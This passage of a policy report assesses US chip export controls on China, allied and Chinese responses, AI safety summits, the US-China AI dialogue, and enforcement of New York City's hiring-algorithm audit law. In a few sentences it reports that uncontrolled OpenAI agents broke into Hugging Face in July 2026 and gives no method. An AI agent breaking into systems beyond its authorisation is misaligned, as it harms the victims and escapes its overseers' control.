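*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China, but far fewer arrived. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government hadn't let them in, and that several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. At least for these chips, the Chinese government was the immediate cause of the shortage,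 so an analyst shouldn't count them as computing power that US controls kept out of China.

### The evidence from trade flows

The most rigorous study of the controls, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), measures trade rather than computing power. This working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports from the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. The data cover 32 categories of goods, from raw materials to finished chips. The paper examines four rounds of US controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

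The study uses a version of difference-in-differences. It compares the change in exports of controlled products to China with the change in exports of other products, or to other countries. It does this separately for the United States and for the other exporters.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | 21% lower |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | No significant change |
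| Chipmaking equipment from the other exporters, on average | 66.2% higher |
| Chipmaking equipment from the EU | 139% higher |
| Chipmaking equipment from Japan | 65% higher |

The increase in equipment from other countries was worth about $11.45 billion relative to the annual average before the controls. It became visible after about eight months and lasted. The researchers interpret it as China adjusting its purchases in case the restrictions tightened. If so, the controls had the opposite of their intended effect on the equipment trade, at least in the short run.

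The 21% figure doesn't mean that the controls stopped a fifth of China's AI chips. The product categories mix advanced chips with ordinary ones that the controls don't cover. Nvidia also has its chips made in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to China may never appear in US export statistics. Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment to China fell after the US measures, and that decline may include some of the effect on AI chips. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the decline to the close ties between Taiwan's industry and that of the United States.

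It is also unclear whether the controls caused the rise in equipment sales. The method accounts for changes in China's overall trade with each country and in each exporter's worldwide sales of a product. But it can't distinguish the effect of the controls from a change in Chinese demand for one type of product. China was subsidising new chip factories during these years, and their owners would have wanted more machines even without the controls. This demand could also explain why US equipment exports didn't fall, since it may have offset the effect of tighter controls.

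### How far Chinese models trail

In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind their US rivals and that the gap was narrowing. It based this on benchmarks, ratings from users' head-to-head comparisons and expert opinion. The estimate is now 18 months old, and developers in both countries have since replaced the models it compared. But it does show that Chinese companies were still close behind after two and a half years of controls.

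They were closer than their supply of chips would suggest. McGuire reports that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If a model's quality depended on computing power alone, a country whose developers had $k$ times less of it would trail by

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 4.2} \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which corresponds to a lag of roughly 16 months. A six-month lag would correspond to only about twice as much computing power. This calculation is crude because it assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into training, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of their disadvantage, perhaps by using more efficient methods, renting chips, or concentrating their computing power on a few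 models.

A lag also doesn't show that the controls caused it. Chinese models might have trailed US ones anyway, because US companies spend far more and started earlier. Chinese developers could also keep training on H800s they had bought legally before the October 2023 ban, so a shortage might not have affected their models until a year or two later. Differences in the quality of researchers could matter too, but McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in talent, data, algorithms and electricity, which would leave chips as the only explanation for a lag. However, he doesn't measure these strengths or compare how much the two countries spend.

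Statements by Chinese developers are better evidence that the shortage affects their work. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has said repeatedly that access to computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. The complaint makes the company's results look more impressive and might encourage Washington to relax the rules, but DeepSeek also had a reason to keep quiet, because Beijing wants to show that the controls have failed. US developers also complain of too few chips, so the statement doesn't show how much of the shortage comes from the controls.

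Chinese chips can substitute for foreign ones to some extent. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, large training runs are possible without Nvidia chips, though the controls have probably made them more expensive and slower to get working. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

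A better test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind on the work that needs the most chips. If the controls are holding them back, they should do relatively well at small, cleverly designed models and relatively badly at very large training runs and at serving many customers. Researchers would also need to compare the lag before and after Chinese chip stockpiles became outdated, and among companies with different access to rented chips.

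### The argument over whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point to the price of smuggled chips. In one case that Epoch AI examined, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. Buyers would not pay double for chips they could order normally, so the controls clearly make chips harder to get. Supporters also expect the shortage to get worse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The size of individual data centres matters too, because the largest training runs need very many chips that can work together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On this view, the controls have worked despite smuggling and would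 work better with stricter enforcement.

Critics answer that the controls have mostly changed how China gets its computing power. Rented and smuggled chips make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total, and sales of foreign chipmaking equipment to China rose. The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. On paper, Chinese buyers now get more of their AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year and finds that the country's AI sector hasn't slowed down. If this lasts, the United States will have gained a few years of advantage but permanently lost influence over Chinese AI.

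The 90% is a share of a market that the controls and Beijing's import limits have shrunk, so it is a poor measure of how many chips Chinese companies have. China's campaign for self-sufficiency began well before October 2022, so the controls are only partly responsible for its results.

Both sides accept that Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's and that Nvidia makes far more of them. They also agree that Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can get, and have obtained large numbers illegally or by renting them. They disagree mainly about whether Chinese chipmakers will solve their memory and manufacturing problems before the advantage in computing power has made a lasting difference to AI models. The evidence so far favours supporters of the controls on the supply of chips inside China, but neither side has shown how the controls have affected the quality of Chinese models.

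### From weaker models to a safer world

None of these studies measures whether delaying or weakening Chinese models lowers the risk of catastrophe, though there is a plausible argument that it does. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model. That head start ends when any developer releases a comparable model. If the controls delay Chinese developers by several months, defenders may gain those months too, provided they use them. The benefit would be largest for models released for anyone to download, since nobody can recall them.

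The controls could also increase the risk from frontier AI. If the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold the country back, it may be less willing to agree on safety measures with the United States and more inclined to hurry. Developers who are short of computing power may use less of it for testing. The controls also place no limit on how many chips US companies can use at home, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a US company, OpenAI.

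## How governments responded to chip controls and AI summits

Export controls can leave a country with fewer chips, but its government still chooses how to respond. Beijing could have bargained for easier terms, bought whatever Nvidia was still allowed to sell, or paid for more factories of its own. America's allies had to decide whether to adopt similar controls, and Washington had to decide whether to keep its own. The countries at the AI summits had to decide whether to follow their declarations with institutions or laws.

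### China's drive for its own chips

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the use of Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment inside China. An Asia Society analysis counters that the controls did not create Beijing's interest in self-sufficiency, which it has pursued since 2014. In its view, the controls served their purpose by making Chinese companies settle for inferior products at a critical time. It cites estimates that SMIC's advanced chips cost 40% to 50% more to make than their Taiwanese equivalents.

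Both analyses could be right, because a drive that began in 2014 could still have accelerated after October 2022. The dates suggest that the government's plans changed less than Chinese companies' purchases did. Beijing set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with about 204 billion and a third in 2024 with about 344 billion. Each was larger than the last, but the five-year intervals look more like a planning cycle than a reaction to the controls. China's target of getting 70% of its chips from domestic sources by 2025 is also older than the controls. It reached only about 30%, according to CSIS.

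Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, began buying a larger share of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Before the controls, domestic companies supplied only 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, according to CSIS. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. If it had risen steadily from zero in 2014 to 15% in 2021, a generous estimate of growth under the earlier policy, and continued at that pace, it would have reached about 24% by 2025, 11 points below the actual figure.

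Earlier US measures probably account for some of those 11 points. Washington restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 and to SMIC in December 2020, so Chinese companies had reason to worry about foreign suppliers well before October 2022. Chinese buyers have also switched to domestic versions of older, simpler chips, which the controls don't cover. CSIS attributes this to fear of future controls, government pressure and better Chinese products, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. As an example of government pressure, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

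CSIS is less convincing when it links the controls to a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022. The controls began in October, so if output had been level until then, it would have had to drop by almost 40% in the last quarter to cause that annual decline.

The controls very likely sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers. But CSIS doesn't show that this was their main effect, because it doesn't compare the switch with the chips China went without.

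### Chips refused and minerals withheld

China has also restricted or discouraged purchases of chips that the US was willing to sell. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the US memory maker Micron. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from ordering it. After the US approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid US chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports, according to CSIS.

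This choice was hard on Chinese developers, who say computing power is what they lack most. Beijing seems unlikely to have made it without the controls, since Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best AI chips without objection from their government until the controls began in October 2022. But the controls may not be the whole explanation. By 2026 Huawei had a product to protect from foreign competition, and governments were protecting favoured companies long before chip controls existed.

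China has also restricted exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. The dates of its main measures show what each may have been answering:

| Chinese measure | Event shortly before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium (3 July 2023) | The Netherlands publishes its limits on chipmaking machines (30 June) | 3 days |
| Export permits for more kinds of graphite (20 October 2023) | The United States tightens its chip controls (17 October) | 3 days |
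| Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (3 December 2024) | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory (2 December) | 1 day |
| Export licences for seven rare earths (4 April 2025) | The United States announces sweeping tariffs (2 April) | 2 days |
| Much broader rare-earth controls (9 October 2025) | The United States extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (29 September) | 10 days |

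Five gaps this short are unlikely to be a coincidence. Such rules take time to draft, so Beijing may have prepared some of them in advance and waited for an occasion to issue them. It introduced the April 2025 licences in response to tariffs, so the chip controls explain only part of the conflict over rare earths.

China's retaliation changed US policy. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, China suspended its newest rare-earth rules and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, each for a year. The two governments later extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

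China has been more restrained about the latest US rule. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A week later, officials from both countries still held two days of talks on farm trade in Beijing, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

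### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of chipmaking machines, both changed their export rules within a year of the US controls. If the United States had acted alone, China could have bought many of the machines it needed elsewhere. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with licences for some of the machines that ASML makes for printing circuits onto silicon. Neither rule names China, but both let officials refuse sales to it.

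US pressure best explains the timing of the Japanese and Dutch controls. American, Japanese and Dutch officials reportedly reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, three months after the US imposed its controls and before either ally had announced its own. The Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's licence to send its most advanced machines to China in 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration.

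The US government could also act without its allies' consent, because US law covers some foreign machines that contain American parts. In October 2023 it used this power to restrict two older ASML models. The Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the same models in September 2024. This gave the Dutch control over licensing but probably had little effect on which machines China could buy.

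The allies did not do everything Washington wanted. Bonnet and colleagues found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU and Japan to China rose sharply through August 2024, despite restrictions on the most advanced machines. In 2026 the Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his own country's decision and opposed a US bill that would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report. His public opposition may suggest that he expected the United States to press the Netherlands again.

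### Washington's reversals

The US government has also reversed several decisions. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant them, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the reversal was part of negotiations over rare-earth magnets. If so, China's mineral controls helped reopen a trade that the US had just closed on national security grounds.

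The Trump administration also withdrew a rule on worldwide chip sales that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could import. The administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The caps were never enforced, though some buyers may have hurried their orders in anticipation.

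In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed companies to apply to sell the H200. According to the Asia Society, supporters of such sales argue that older chips do little harm and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. The Asia Society itself disagrees, arguing that a company serving millions of users needs large numbers of decent chips more than it needs the best ones.

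Few H200s reached Chinese customers. The US government described the exports as minimal in July 2026, and on 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

The rule of 16 November 2026 moved US policy back towards restriction. According to Head Topics, it requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. Trump had meanwhile put off tougher limits, telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. He also suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell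 chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them.

A government that saw chip controls mainly as protection against catastrophe would be less likely to relax them in exchange for magnets or a share of Nvidia's revenue. These reversals are therefore fairly strong evidence that other aims have guided US licensing since 2025, even if some officials also worry about dangerous models.

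### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The clearest change that followed was a series of new institutes to test and study AI.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit. Japan announced one the next month and opened it in February 2024. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, the same month that an international network of these institutes first met. Singapore, India and Australia have also named or announced institutes.

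So many governments would probably not have set up the same kind of institute, with nearly the same name, in little more than a year without the summits, which gave them a model to copy and a date for announcing their own. Not every institute began with a summit, though. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023, and Canada set aside money for its institute before the Seoul summit. After the success of ChatGPT, many governments would have wanted expert advice anyway.

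The evidence that the summits led to any laws is weaker. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, but its legislators had been debating AI bills since 2020. The law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit. Britain has hosted a summit and founded the best-known institute, but has not given it any legal power over developers.

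Britain and the United States, which announced the first AI safety institutes, later changed direction. Both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Within days, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name as well.

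The institutes' work changed less than their new names suggest. Both kept testing models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and the British one narrowed its work towards severe risks. The refusals at Paris are clearer evidence than the new names that neither government felt bound to continue what it had started at Bletchley.

The best evidence on other countries comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The study covers the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer by the study's definition. The researchers looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

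Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, nobody had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. AISI and CAISI have the same limitation, and the countries that copied these institutes seem to have copied it too.

Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the organisations responsible for these provisions had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The summits can't have created those organisations, though they may have given them new work. The study records which provisions existed on 30 July 2026, not when or why each government adopted them, so it can't measure the summits' effect. It shows that by then most governments had included AI risk in their documents but required little of the companies that build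 the models.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to set up a separate channel for communicating about serious incidents. The same package included proposed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and further work on rare-earth shortages, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents would justify using it. By 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

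The two sides had promised another exchange by November. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave the date as 27 November, but no public account has confirmed that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

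Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. That would go further than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not specific limits on military systems.

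Fear of an accident explains part of this. Before the September summit, Bessent said that officials had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Two months earlier, uncontrolled OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In their review of earlier research, Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only through existing institutions.

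The Hugging Face breach can't have started the talks, however, because Washington and Beijing had already agreed in May to launch them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The breach may have influenced the later decision to set up an incident channel. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, early enough to have influenced the May agreement, but no official is known to have given it as a reason. The former US officials Chow quotes valued the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, which a government that feared only its rival would also want to know.

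The way the two governments organised the dialogue suggests that trade bargaining played a larger role. They held the first session during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, as they do in the trade negotiations. An AI dialogue requires little of either government and gives leaders something to announce while they argue about tariffs and minerals.

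The lack of detail is weaker evidence of insincerity than it might seem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Even California's law evidently did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. Two governments that sincerely feared a catastrophe could still be too suspicious of each other to agree on more.

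Concern about AI risk best explains the subject of the talks, but wider bargaining better explains their setting, their leadership and probably their timing. Fear of catastrophe would become a more plausible explanation if the two governments staffed the channel with technical experts and kept it open even when trade relations broke down. The November chip rule was a mild test. China objected, but on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. A harder test could come if Trump and Xi fail to extend the trade truce when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

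## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

With Local Law 144, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The law is a useful test of whether rules work better when they target a measurable harm, because discrimination by hiring software is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

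The city enacted the law in late 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out what an employer that uses one must do:

- hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity;
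- post a summary of the latest audit on its website;
- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

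If a hypothetical tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

### What the students found

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers, and found two more audit reports.

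| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5.2%) | 12 (4.5%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (4.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Some of the others may have sent notices directly to applicants, which the students could not see because they didn't apply for any jobs.

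The 4.6% is probably too high. In the law's first month, the researchers had found 14 employers with audit reports, and they added these to the list of 511 from which they drew the 391 at random. If all 14 stayed on the list, about 11 would have ended up in the sample, leaving roughly seven reports among the other 380 employers, or 2%. Gerchick et al. (2025), who collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, also found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most employers on the Cornell list had hired the university's graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

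### Null compliance

These figures can't show that any particular employer is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send its notices by email. It may also be using a tool in violation of the law because it hasn't heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has kept its audit private. Or it may have posted the documents where applicants are unlikely to find them.

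The researchers call this situation null compliance. An outsider can't count the absence of a report as a violation, because only the employer knows whether it uses a tool the law covers. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate the compliance rate.

The city's definition gives employers a lot of freedom to decide that they aren't covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One bases 50% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 20% on a written test, so it needs an audit. The other bases 40% on the score and 60% on the interview, so it doesn't, even though the software is equally biased at both companies. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's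 conclusion that it is exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. It found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. Industry lobbying had also narrowed the definition of a tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors who did get work often struggled to obtain data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem is, and some of the same researchers worked on both studies. However, the employers' replies to the Cornell emails fit this account.

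Companies also define many of their own duties under California's SB 53, but a developer can't escape that law's thresholds by describing its internal decisions differently, so New York's law is weaker in that respect.

### What employers did differently

The law did change what companies published. Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports a month after enforcement began, 14 from employers and five from software vendors. Gerchick et al. found 44 by November 2024, covering 116 audits. The two searches differed, so the number of reports may have grown more slowly than these counts suggest. But few employers would have had a reason to publish tables of impact ratios by race and sex if the city had not required them.

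A few employers also changed their hiring. One told the Cornell team that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers in the city had avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Giving up software that saves recruiters time is a bigger step than posting a document. But applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software discriminate less than it did, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

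Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from 13 published audit reports, only nine were below 0.8, but employers with good results have more reason to publish them. Rejected applicants could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a lawsuit, which could cost the employer more than the city's fines. Those fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same software, so a published ratio may mostly describe applicants to other companies.

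There are no comparable ratios from before July 2023, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. Many companies hire for the same kinds of job in New York and in cities without such a law, so researchers could better test the law's effect by comparing how selection rates changed in each place after July 2023. But they would need applicant records that the law doesn't require companies to share.

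### The state audit of December 2025

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the system "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested this approach by interviewing officials, reading the department's procedures, and calling the city's 311 helpline pretending to have complaints about hiring tools, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that advises employers on the law.

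DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. But lost calls explain only part of the shortage of complaints. If the helpline lost real complaints at the same rate, people made about four times as many by phone as the department received, which is still few for a city of this size. The greater obstacle is probably that rejected applicants seldom know whether software assessed them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

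The auditors also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already checked. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

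The 17 potential violations don't show that half of the companies broke the law, because they are unproven and one company can account for several. But the sample makes the result more worrying, because the department took the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. These employers had at least tried to comply. The check could not find employers that used a tool and published nothing.

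The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is not very reassuring, because the department rarely looked for violations and, when it did look, missed most of the potential ones. The point about resources is more persuasive. Mayuga (2025), then head of the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. She described its approach as "education-first".

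The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included routing complaints properly, consulting the technology office and reviewing bias audits more thoroughly. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The first two would have helped most in showing how many employers ignore the law.

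Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate without first receiving a complaint. The Comptroller found that the law did allow proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have enforced the law more actively without changing it.

### A more aggressive department

The city's enforcement of other laws has since become much tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. That month the department also reached a $131.5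 million settlement with DoorDash over its treatment of delivery workers, which shows that it can impose large costs on a company when it has the evidence.

Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies also issued a policy statement on AI enforcement. According to WilmerHale, the department issued a statement that autumn warning companies against using algorithms to make decisions in ways that might harm workers. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

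None of these steps is a case under Local Law 144. The new analysts could supply the expertise the department lacked, but they would still have to work out how each employer weighs its software's score. The department itself wrote the three narrow conditions that define a covered tool, so it could make this easier by rewriting them.

### Why the law was weak

An auditor with the right data can calculate an impact ratio with simple division, so these problems were not caused by difficulty in measuring the harm. Better enforcement would not solve all of them. Even if inspectors visited every employer in the city, an employer with a ratio of 0.5 could publish it, notify applicants and keep using the tool while complying fully with the law.

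The law depends on applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. Yet the students, who were trained and knew what to look for, often failed to find the documents after clicking through an average of 17 or more pages. None of the audit reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Employers also don't have to offer another form of assessment unless a different law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

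Other rules aimed at present harms give regulators and courts more power to stop harmful conduct, and there is stronger evidence that some of them, including certain privacy laws, have had an effect. New York's approach is unusually lenient even among hiring rules. Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Federal law already requires an employer whose tool puts a protected group at a disadvantage to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business.

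Federal law can also cover companies and harms that Local Law 144 leaves out. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* calls *Mobley v. Workday* the leading case on who is liable for automated hiring decisions. In it, a man who had applied for more than 150 jobs accuses a software vendor of discriminating against older applicants. New York's law doesn't bind vendors, and its audits don't cover age. A federal court allowed his claims against Workday to proceed in July 2024, and in May 2025 it conditionally allowed others to join the age discrimination claim. The allegations are unproven, and there is no evidence yet that the lawsuit or the Illinois ban has changed how employers hire. But both could force a company to fix a biased tool or stop using it, which Local Law 144 doesn't require after a bad audit.

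## Privacy law, public audits and orders against AI products

New York's audit law is a weak example of regulation aimed at present harms. There is much better evidence of what several other measures changed, including a European privacy law, orders against individual products, and an academic test with no legal force.

### The companies named in a face-analysis audit

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Existing test collections contained few women or darker-skinned people, so they assembled a more balanced one from portraits of members of parliament. The products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified very few lighter-skinned men, but the least accurate one misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December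 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

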